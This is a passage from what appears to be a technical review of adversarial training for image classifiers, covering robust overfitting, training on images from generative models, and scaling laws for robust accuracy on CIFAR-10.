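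The group suggested that robust training depends on low-level features such as local texture, which MixUp tends to destroy throughout the image but patching preserves within each region. MixUp's blending also lowers the contrast of each photograph while the attacker can still change every pixel value by up to 8/255, which probably makes the training task harder.

To test the idea, the group trained networks with each of RandAugment's operations separately, at two strengths, and compared each with the median operation. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Posterizing, which reduces the number of colour levels, lowered it by up to 4.2 points, and solarizing, which inverts only the bright values, lowered it by up to 2.2. Most other operations stayed within a point of the median. Removing these three operations raised RandAugment's robust accuracy with averaging from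 55.46% to 56.51%, and combining the reduced set with CutMix gave 58.09%.

These results support only part of the explanation, because inversion hurt performance the most even though it preserves every edge and outline. Colour may matter as much as texture, or the network may waste capacity on kinds of images that never occur in the test set.

### What causes robust overfitting

CutMix and web images both reduce robust overfitting, but neither explains why it happens. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) looked for the training images responsible. Removing images with a small loss under attack eliminated the overfitting, while removing images that the network still got badly wrong under attack left it unchanged. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped. Yu and colleagues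 argued that as a network becomes more robust, the attack becomes too weak for the network to learn anything more from these images, and fitting them further is harmful. This is consistent with the absence of robust overfitting when ε is small, because most images then have a small loss from early in training, leaving little to fit later.

Theory suggests why a network might memorise its training images instead of becoming robust in general. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023; published at a conference in 2025) describes a classifier that gives a training image's label to everything within the allowed distance of that image and behaves like an ordinary, non-robust classifier everywhere else. It has perfect robust accuracy on the training set and good clean accuracy on new images, but little robustness on new images, which is an extreme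 version of what happens on CIFAR-10. For N training images with D values each, it needs only about N·D more parameters than an ordinary classifier, while a truly robust classifier can need a number that grows exponentially with D. This exponential requirement is a worst case and may not apply to photographs, but Li and Li also proved that adversarial training leads a small network to this kind of memorisation on a simple artificial dataset.

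Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied which features a network loses when it overfits. Some features, such as wheels, are shared by several classes. In a photograph of a car, wheels help the network rule out frogs and deer, but they also raise the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on shared features. Wei and colleagues found that the features used for different classes became more similar until robust accuracy peaked, and less similar afterwards. Training the network to match a teacher network's probabilities, instead of a single correct class, preserved the shared features and reduced overfitting. This may help explain why MixUp and CutMix, which mix labels, prevented overfitting in DeepMind's experiments, while Cutout, which keeps a single label,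 did not. The connection is speculative, because the mixed labels reflect how much of each image was used rather than real similarities between classes.

The most recent account attributes robust overfitting to images that a network cannot learn robustly. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each of four architectures, using six methods and ten random seeds. For each architecture, they counted the training images that all 60 networks misclassified under attack at peak performance. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,697 for a WRN-28-10. In their mathematical model, a network that can't represent the real features of these images memorises random noise in them instead, and the noise eventually outweighs what the network has learned from other images. A teacher network whose predictions on these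 images are uncertain prevents this, while a confident teacher makes it worse, even if it is more robust.

Lee and Chung's explanation is hard to reconcile with two earlier findings. Yu and colleagues still saw overfitting after removing the high-loss images, which should have included the unlearnable ones. Larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images, but Rice and colleagues found a large gap between peak and final robust accuracy at every network width. Timing may explain part of the conflict. An image that is unlearnable when robust accuracy peaks can have a small loss later, once the network has memorised it, and Yu and colleagues traced most of the harm to images whose loss fell late in training. The cause remains unsettled, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists explanations based on what networks can represent, on the stability of training and on how training unfolds.

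## Training on images from generative models

CutMix recombines photographs from the training set, so its images stay close to ones the network has already seen. A generative model learns to produce new images that resemble those it was trained on. In 2021 the DeepMind group trained such models on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images and used the output in place of web images, which came from a collection that its makers had withdrawn. The best network reached 66.10% robust accuracy, about the same as the 65.88% the group had reached with web images in 2020.

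Earlier work gave little reason to expect this. Most researchers believed that generated images were not diverse enough to train a classifier as well as the originals do. Adding them to ImageNet's training set had raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points. PixelDefend, which also relied on a generative model, had failed under stronger attacks. The DeepMind method uses the generative model only in training, so the attacker faces a plain classifier that AutoAttack can test properly.

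### From 50,000 images to 100 million

The method in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* has three steps:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the same 50,000 images. The classifier, a WRN-28-10, isn't robust but has a clean accuracy of 95.68%.
2. Sample new images from the generative model and use the ordinary classifier to assign pseudo-labels. Most experiments used 100,000 images per class, or a million in total. The largest used 100 million.
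3. Train the robust classifier on batches that mix original and generated images.

The third step minimises

α · E_train [ max over δ of L( f(x + δ), y ) ] + (1 − α) · E_gen [ max over δ of L( f(x + δ), f_NR(x) ) ]

Here f is the robust classifier, f_NR is the non-robust one, and α is the share of original images. Setting α = 1 gives standard adversarial training, while α = 0 trains the robust classifier only on generated images. Uesato and colleagues had used the same objective with fixed pseudo-labels, but here the unlabeled images come from a generative model. In practice the group used the TRADES loss, along with SiLU and weight averaging from its 2020 recipe.

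### Blurry samples still help

The group first tried a very crude generator. They took the 5,000 training images in each class and reduced each image to 200 coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation. For each class, they then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the coordinates, drew random points from it and turned the points back into images, which were extremely blurry.

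These images still raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%, a gain of 0.93 points, when 80% of each batch consisted of original images. The size of the gain is uncertain, because ten baseline runs had a spread of 0.39 points and the group reported the best of several mixtures. But every mixture with 50% to 90% original images improved on the baseline, which would be unlikely if the gain were due only to chance. With fewer than 50% original images, robust accuracy dropped.

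### When generated images are enough

To explain this, the group asked when training on generated images alone would give a classifier as robust as training on unlimited real images with perfect labels. Let f* be the true labelling of realistic images, μ the distribution of real images and μ̂ the distribution of generated ones. The group stated four conditions:

1. The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly: f_NR(x) = f*(x).
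2. The generator produces every kind of realistic image exactly as often as it really occurs: μ̂(W) = μ(W) for every measurable set W of realistic images.
3. The generator never produces an adversarial example for the ordinary classifier: μ̂({x + δ : f_NR(x + δ) ≠ f_NR(x)}) = 0, for realistic x and allowed δ.
4. The generator has some chance of producing every kind of realistic image: μ̂(W) > 0 for every open set W of realistic images.

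For a network of limited capacity, accurate labels (condition 1) and an accurate distribution (condition 2) are sufficient, because they make the two training problems identical.

For a network of unlimited capacity, conditions 1, 3 and 4 are sufficient, and the distribution no longer has to be accurate. Such a network can fit all the generated images, even if most are unrealistic. If it makes no errors under attack on any of them, and they include every kind of realistic image with the right label, then it makes none on realistic images either. A small network can't fit them all, and unrealistic images take up capacity it needs for realistic ones.

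The third condition is plausible, since random sampling rarely produces an adversarial example. But the proof of the unlimited-capacity result assumes the loss can reach zero on all generated images. Two generated images with different labels can lie so close together that their allowed changes overlap, and no classifier can label both correctly under every attack. The third condition only partly rules this out. The blurry Gaussian images also fail the fourth condition, strictly speaking, because they are essentially combinations of 200 patterns per class, and real photographs contain finer detail. The theory therefore makes the Gaussian result less surprising but does not fully explain it.

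### Breaking the conditions on purpose

The group then violated the conditions one at a time. To test the first, they replaced the ordinary classifier with one that was only 74.47% accurate. With a million images from their best generator, robust accuracy fell from 60.73% to 58.15% on a WRN-28-10 and from 63.58% to 59.83% on a WRN-70-16. Both results were still above the 57.14% that the largest network reached without added images. Generated images can therefore help even when their pseudo-labels are fairly poor, as Uesato and colleagues had found with real images.

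Testing the other conditions requires a known "true" distribution, so the group used the output of BigGAN, an image generator, as a stand-in for real photographs. They trained on mixtures of Gaussian and BigGAN samples and tested on new BigGAN samples. As the share of BigGAN samples in training rose, networks of every size made fewer errors under attack, until they made almost none.

The coverage test kept 99% of the training images as Gaussian samples and drew the other 1% from zero to ten of the BigGAN classes. Robust accuracy rose with the number of classes, and larger networks benefited more. With all ten classes, the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy was 17.37 points higher than a ResNet-18's. This fits the theory that network capacity can make up for a poor generator if coverage is good.

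A network trained only on BigGAN images reached about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set. BigGAN images are unusually easy to classify, so the near-perfect scores on them are weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

### Five generators compared

Besides the Gaussian, the group tested four neural generators. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into codes and to turn random codes into images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to distinguish generated images from real ones and another to generate images that the first misclassifies as real. DDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

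The usual measure of such models is FID, which compares the mean and covariance of features that a standard network, Inception, extracts from real and generated images. A model that copied its training set would get an almost perfect FID, so the group added a test based on nearest neighbours. They took 10,000 generated, 10,000 training and 10,000 test images and used the same features to find the closest other image to each generated one. With an ideal generator, each of the three sets would supply a third of these neighbours.

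| Generator | FID | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Closest to a generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 117.62 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.73% |

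The robust accuracies are for a WRN-28-10 trained with a million samples and the best mixture for each generator. The comparison slightly favours VDVAE and BigGAN, because for these two the group generated five million images and kept those that the ordinary classifier scored highest.

By comparison, 90% of MixUp images were closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image. In a similar test for the March 2021 preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues found that 30% of real web images were closest to a training image, 29% to a test image and 41% to another web image. Of the three neural generators they tested, DDPM came closest to this pattern, and only its samples stopped robust overfitting.

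### Why the better FID gave the worse result

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but its images improved robust accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 6.3 for DDPM. The DeepMind group suggested that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised its training set, because its images were closest to training images a little more often than to test images. That evidence is weak because the difference is 0.9 points, which chance could easily produce with 10,000 samples. When the group repeated the test with features from another network, DDPM's images were also closest to training images more often than to test images, by almost five points.

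Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, found a more convincing explanation. This group, mainly at Princeton, independently had the same idea of training on DDPM samples. They began by asking how much robustness carries over from generated images to real ones. They defined a classifier's average robustness, Rob, as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, and proved that

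| Rob(h, generated) − Rob(h, real) | ≤ W(real, generated)

for any classifier h, provided that the classes are equally common in both sets. W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one would pair real images with generated images of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The bound holds because two images of the same class at distance d cannot differ by more than d in their distance to the nearest error.

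Nobody can reliably compute W for photographs from samples alone, so Sehwag and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker altered both. Without an attacker, this is too easy to be informative. Even a four-layer network could identify the output of every generator they tried almost perfectly. With an attacker, accuracy falls towards 50% as the allowed change ε grows, and it falls sooner when the two kinds of images are more alike. Their measure, called ARC, is the area under this curve:

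ARC = ∫ ( R(ε) − ½ ) dε

R(ε) is the best accuracy that a classifier can reach against changes of size ε. A lower ARC is better.

For each of seven generators, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated images and no real ones, then measured its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Ranking the generators by ARC gave the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy, while ranks based on FID were off by 1.7 places on average.

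| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

DDPM images need only very small changes to become indistinguishable from photographs, while StyleGAN images need larger ones. A robust classifier trained on StyleGAN images therefore probably learns some features that are reliable in those images but not in photographs. FID does not measure this difference because it is computed without adversarial perturbations.

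Sehwag and colleagues proved only that W, the distance in the theorem, is at least four times ARC. A high ARC therefore shows that a generator is far from the real images, but a low one does not prove that it is close. Label quality may also have affected the comparison, because their StyleGAN produced images for a requested class, whereas a classifier labeled the DDPM samples.

Another problem with FID is that it rates images from diffusion models as less realistic than people do, as Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*.

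### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, measured with the group's full suite of attacks.

| Network | No added images | 1 million DDPM images | 100 million DDPM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | – | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

With 100 million generated images, even the small ResNet-18 was more robust than the best earlier network trained without external data. Clean accuracy also improved, reaching 88.74% for the largest network. That network's robust accuracy was 66.11% under the full AutoAttack, whose gradient-free attack found no errors that the other attacks had missed, so gradient masking is unlikely.

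The networks in the last column had more images and also trained five times as long, for the equivalent of 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 400. That amounts to about 100 million images, including originals, so a network saw most generated images at most once. The study doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of more images.

The 66.10% was only 0.23 points higher than the best RobustBench entry at the time, counting those that used external data. It was below the 66.56% that the same group had reported in March with web images and CutMix. Each real image helped much more than each generated one. Half a million web images had made the WRN-70-16 over two points more robust than a million generated images did.

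Rebuffi and colleagues also combined DDPM images with CutMix. Robust accuracy rose from 63.58% to 64.20% on the WRN-70-16 but stayed at 60.73% on the WRN-28-10. Under the ℓ2 bound of 128/255, both networks improved, and the larger one reached 80.38%, close to the 80.53% achieved with web images in 2020.

Sehwag and colleagues obtained similar results on CIFAR-10. With DDPM images, a WRN-34-10 reached 60.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the public TRADES network. Some of that gain may come from other differences in training. With randomized smoothing and ten million generated images, they also reached a guaranteed accuracy of 66.2% at ε = 2/255, 2.4 points more than Carmon and colleagues reached with web images.

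### Results on other datasets

| Benchmark and ℓ∞ bound | Network | Without generated images | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 30.03% | 33.49% | +3.46 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 60.90% | +4.07 |
| TinyImageNet, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 21.56% | 26.66% | +5.10 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-152 | 44.44% | 45.30% | +0.86 |

For TinyImageNet, the DeepMind group used a diffusion model trained on the full ImageNet, which contains many more images, so the gain there doesn't show what a generator can do with the benchmark's own training set. On CIFAR-100, generated images were hardly better than CutMix alone, which had brought the same network to 33.24%. One likely reason is that the ordinary classifier was only 79.98% accurate on CIFAR-100 and produced worse pseudo-labels. On SVHN, generated images were clearly better than CutMix, which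 had gained just half a point.

ImageNet already has more than a million training images, so five million generated ones add little. The gain also depended on the length of training and the size of the network. The ResNet-152 gained 2.27 points after 100 epochs but only 0.86 after 200, which suggests that part of the benefit was faster learning. A ResNet-50 gained 0.18 points. The group saw this as further evidence that small networks can't make use of imperfect samples. Sehwag and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

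Generated images have since become more useful on ImageNet. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) added four million images from a newer diffusion model. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 49.4% to 54.3% for ConvNeXt-B and from 51.6% to 54.9% for ViT-B/16. Unlike the 2021 networks, both had already learned general visual features through large-scale pretraining, so the better generator may account for only part of the difference from the 2021 results.

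### The objection that no information is added

A generator trained on 50,000 images knows nothing about the world beyond those images. It seems to follow that its samples can't teach a classifier anything that the originals could not. The formal version of this objection is the data processing inequality. If X is the source of the data, D the training set and Z anything computed from D alone, then

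I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures the information that one quantity carries about another. As *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out, the randomness used in sampling does not help, because it is unrelated to the source. *Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* (2024) goes further and concludes that a classifier trained on samples can't outperform one trained on the real data behind them, unless the generator has also learned from other data.

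The inequality is a theorem, but it does not imply this conclusion about classifiers, and the CIFAR-10 results contradict the conclusion. DeepMind's WRN-28-10 reached 58.43% robust accuracy on real test images when trained only on DDPM samples, compared with 54.44% when trained only on the original images. Sehwag and colleagues measured 53.1% and 48.7%, respectively, for a ResNet-18.

The inequality limits what a perfect learner could extract from the 50,000 images. Adversarial training is far from perfect, as robust overfitting shows, so processing the same images in another way can improve the result without exceeding that limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues more generally that standard information theory assumes unlimited computation, and that a fixed transformation of the data can create usable information for a learner with limited computation.

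Generated data can also help outside image classification. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion. Adding the model's samples to the original data made estimates about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of simulation. The estimates stopped improving beyond a certain number of samples because the original data limited their accuracy.

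The DeepMind group's explanation is that generated images are diverse and complement the training set. They come from roughly the same distribution as the originals but do not duplicate them. The nearest-neighbour results and later studies of memorisation support this. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) shows near-copies of CIFAR-10 photographs among the samples of several public GANs and of DDPM. But such copies are rare. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) reports finding 1,280 memorised images in a search through about a million samples from 16 diffusion models. Diversity alone doesn't answer the objection, though, because it doesn't explain how a generator can produce a frog that is realistic but different from those in the training set.

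### Knowledge about inputs and knowledge about labels

Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, a 2022 conference paper, took up the objection directly. They studied linear and logistic regression, where they could calculate the errors. Suppose a label depends on the inputs through the weights θ₀, plus noise, and the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. The best ordinary model is θ₀ itself. The best robust model is

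θ_ε = (I + λΣ⁻¹)⁻¹ θ₀

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that depends on the strength of the attack. If the inputs vary independently, the formula multiplies each weight by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the variance of that input. With λ = 1, the weight of an input with variance 9 keeps 90% of its size, while the weight of an input with variance 0.25 keeps only 20%. A robust model should rely less on inputs that vary little, because an attacker can easily imitate their natural variation.

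Finding the best robust model therefore requires information about how the inputs vary, as well as how they relate to the labels. Unlabeled images provide the first kind of information. The best ordinary model does not depend on Σ, and without an attack, training on pseudo-labels only reproduces the classifier that assigned them. This would explain why web images helped so much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

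Xing and colleagues then considered a generator trained on the same data. Suppose that input features far apart are almost unrelated, as distant pixels often are. Assuming this makes it possible to estimate Σ much more accurately from the same samples. A generator can have the assumption built in, but standard adversarial training has no simple way to use it. Adding generated samples gives adversarial training the benefit of the assumption, even though those samples contain no new observations.

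Their theory also covers poor generators. A few bad samples can help by reducing random error, but many pull the model towards the wrong distribution unless they get a lower weight. Consistent with this, DeepMind's blurry images helped when they made up 10% to 50% of each batch and hurt when they made up more.

These results are for linear models and ℓ2 attacks, and most assume that the generator is independent of the training set. In *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025), Xing extended the analysis to two-layer networks and found that they predict about as well as a linear model with a particular penalty on large weights. Nobody has shown which assumptions about photographs make DDPM so useful. These assumptions may come from its design and its training task, removing noise, since both differ from the classifier's.

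### Using the diffusion model's internal features

Huang and colleagues used a diffusion model's internal features, the values that its layers compute while removing noise, as well as its samples. These features might be another way to pass on anything the model has learned about photographs that adversarial training misses. A simple classifier on top of the features withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network, but was far less robust than an adversarially trained one.

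They therefore used the features as an additional training target. For each image, the frozen diffusion model receives a slightly noisy copy, and the robust classifier receives the attacked version. A small extra network translates the classifier's features into those of the diffusion model, and training rewards agreement between the two:

L = L_AT − λ · cos( g(h(x + δ)), d(x_t) )

L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, h is the classifier's features, g is the extra network, d is the diffusion features and x_t is the noisy copy. The weight λ was 1.2. The diffusion model and the extra network are not needed after training, so the finished classifier is as fast as before.

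| Generated images | Network | Samples only | Samples and features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 55.27% | 57.71% | +2.44 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 63.35% | 64.09% | +0.74 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% | +0.55 |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 66.41% | 67.68% | +1.27 |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 71.31% | 72.03% | +0.72 |

The samples in this table come from a newer diffusion model than DDPM, also trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The features helped most when there were no generated images, so the features and the images probably provide some of the same information. With a million images, training twice as long without the features gave 63.96%, almost as much as adding the features. On the WRN-28-10 with 20 million images, the features also raised clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%.

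Huang and colleagues tested whether features from any network trained on noisy images would suffice. They trained the same architecture to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, and used its features as the target. Robust accuracy with a million generated images fell to 62.62%, lower than with no feature target. Learning to generate images, not just exposure to noise, therefore seems to matter.

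Huang and colleagues also found that generated images and diffusion features had opposite effects on how many principal components of the classifier's features were needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The number was 14 with standard adversarial training, 11 when generated images were added, and 42 when the diffusion features were added instead. They linked the reduction to an earlier finding that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggested that image quality may not be the main reason generated images help. The performance of DeepMind's network trained only on DDPM samples is consistent with that finding, with robust accuracy of about 64% on new generated images and 58% on real ones.

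## How robust accuracy grows with model size, data and compute

After 2021, other groups kept DeepMind's combination of TRADES, weight averaging and generated images and enlarged its parts. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model also trained only on CIFAR-10. EDM's images have an FID of 1.82, compared with about 3.2 for DDPM. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combined the same number of generated images with a redesigned Wide ResNet. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 300 million images and a larger network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Wide ResNet with a vision transformer,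 which cuts an image into small patches and learns how they relate.

### The records on CIFAR-10

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. DeepMind's result with generated images was the best among methods that used no external data, but it was not an overall record.

| Year | Work | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet | None | 44% |
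| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | WRN-34-10 | None | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 from the web | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues (DeepMind) | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 from the web | 65.88% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues (DeepMind) | WRN-70-16 | The same source, with CutMix | 66.56% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues (DeepMind) | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 66.11% |
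| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 74.97% |

*Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 review by Brau, Piras and colleagues, still lists the 74% reached in 2024 as the best result. The transformer scores 74.97% on the same standard test, about a percentage point higher, although one table in its paper gives 74.94%.

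Two other approaches also reach this range, but both modify the network as well as training it. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters…* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.32% for a network that adds noise to each image and then filters it. They rank this second under AutoAttack and claim a record only among models without postprocessing. The higher entry is apparently MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes the internal features of an already trained network sparser, so its score has little bearing on how training scales.

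### A naive extrapolation

When DeepMind went from one million to 100 million generated images and trained five times as long, the robust accuracy of its WRN-70-16 rose from 63.58% to 66.10%, a gain of 1.26 points for each tenfold increase in data. At that rate, gaining the remaining 23.9 points to reach 90% would take roughly 19 more tenfold increases, for a total of about 10²⁷ images.

This estimate is crude because it rests on a straight line through two measurements, which differed in both the number of images and the length of training. The linear trend also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy has to level off before 100%. Most importantly, the estimate holds only if the generator, the network and the training recipe stay as they were in 2021.

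That assumption failed within two years. Wang and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps with half as many generated images, and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. At DeepMind's rate of improvement, that 4.6-point gain would have taken more than 1,000 times as much data. With a million images from a newer diffusion model, the smaller WRN-28-10 reached 63.35%, almost exactly what DeepMind had achieved with 100 million DDPM images. Wang and colleagues also changed some training settings, so the better images may not account for the whole gain.

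### Fitting a law to more than 200 networks

Bartoldson and colleagues replaced the two-point line with a scaling law fitted to many training runs. This formula predicts performance from network size and the amount of data. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on generated images alone.

The images came in seven levels of quality. Five sets came from EDM, which produces worse images when it takes fewer denoising steps. Its FID was 35.5 with five steps and 1.82 with twenty. Two other generators supplied slightly better images, with FIDs of 1.76 and 1.65. The training sets held between 5 million and 100 million images, except that three of the EDM sets had at most 30 million. Each network saw almost every image only once, so longer runs always used more data.

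For each run, they measured the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step PGD attack. They then fitted this formula:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss that a larger network could remove, and the second is the loss that more images could remove. E′ remains however large the network and the dataset become. Image quality affects two of the constants:

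E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

The fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Worse images raise E′, the loss that scaling cannot remove. They also lower B′, so additional images reduce the loss by less.

To convert loss into robust accuracy, the researchers fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For example, for a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.064 for network size, 0.109 for data and 0.561 for the remainder, which add up to 0.734. The predicted robust accuracy is 70.7% against the PGD attack, and accuracy against AutoAttack is usually about a point lower. The data term is larger than the size term, so training a smaller network on more images would be a better use of the same computation.

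### Dividing the computation between network and data

To find the best division, one needs the cost of a run. A forward pass through a Wide ResNet takes about 290 arithmetic operations per parameter, because a convolution applies the same weights at many places in the image. Each step of adversarial training takes as much computation per image as 27 forward passes. The ten-step attack accounts for 21 of them, and the TRADES loss and its gradient for the other 6. An ordinary training step takes 3. The total is therefore

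operations ≈ 7,822 · N · D

Minimising the loss for a fixed number of operations C gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The exponents are 0.48 and 0.52, close to those for language models. With ten times the computation, both the network and the dataset should be about three times larger. Poor images shift this balance toward a larger network. A separate fit to the images with an FID of 35.5 gave exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the data.

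Bartoldson and colleagues tested the advice by training a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, with the same amount of computation that Wang and colleagues had used for a network with 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, and the larger one 70.69%. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss, so a developer who wants a fast classifier can reasonably choose a smaller network and train it longer.

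For their record, they trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters for 500 million image presentations, using 300 million different generated images and showing one real image for every seven generated ones. The formula predicts about 73.5% for a run of this size, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula therefore extrapolated successfully, though only to roughly six times the computation of the largest run used to fit it.

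### The predicted plateau

The next table uses the published constants to estimate accuracy at larger compute budgets, each split optimally between model size and data. Accuracy again means accuracy against the 40-step PGD attack.

| Operations | Images with FID 1.65 | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 70% | 74% |
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²² | 76% | 81% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
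| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report therefore assumes perfect images. With the same constants and the best images they had, the limit is about 84%. At 10²¹ operations, switching to perfect images would improve robust accuracy more than a tenfold increase in computation would.

Training the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The researchers estimate that matching people, who classified roughly 90% of the attacked images correctly in their small study, would take about 10³⁰. 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need some 3,000 years to do that many. The constants imply a network with about 3 trillion parameters and a training set of some 45 trillion perfect images.

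Returns fall steadily because each tenfold increase in computation removes about 24% of the loss that scaling can still remove. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations adds about 3 points with current images, while going from 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ adds about a third of a point with perfect images. Compared with the naive extrapolation, the law therefore predicts that the next few points will take less computation and the last ones more.

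### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

An estimate at 10³⁰ operations is for more than a billion times as many operations as any run used to fit the formula. No run used images with an FID below 1.65, so the column for perfect images also requires extrapolating to better image quality.

The plateau depends partly on the choice of formula, because any formula with a constant such as E′ must level off. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no such constant, to the lowest loss at each amount of computation. A third formula allowed for networks overfitting sooner on poor images. For 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the plain power law predicts a loss of 0.50, the main formula 0.61 and the third 0.63, or accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The researchers regard the three approaches as supporting similar conclusions, which is fair for choosing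 the size of the next network, but a nine-point difference is large for estimating the height of the plateau.

The formula's use of FID to measure image quality is another weakness. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM in DeepMind's comparison but improved robustness less. Most of the differences in quality in this study came from running one generator for fewer steps, and FID probably ranks such images correctly. A future generator with an FID near zero might help more or less than the formula predicts. The formula also does not fit small networks trained on large sets of good images, which the researchers left out because these networks stopped improving earlier than it predicts.

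Cheaper computation would make the larger runs affordable sooner, but it would not raise the plateau. If the price of an operation halved every two years, it would take about 60 years for a run of 10³⁰ operations to cost as much as the 2024 record did. A better architecture or training method could change the constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress has to come from such improvements.

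### A flatter curve from fixed data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had found even smaller returns. They trained 320 Wide ResNets with different sizes, losses, activation functions and numbers of attack steps, some of them with a million of DeepMind's generated images. They divided the range of computation into 19 intervals, took the best AutoAttack result in each, and fitted

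accuracy = 50.86 · (operations)^0.01

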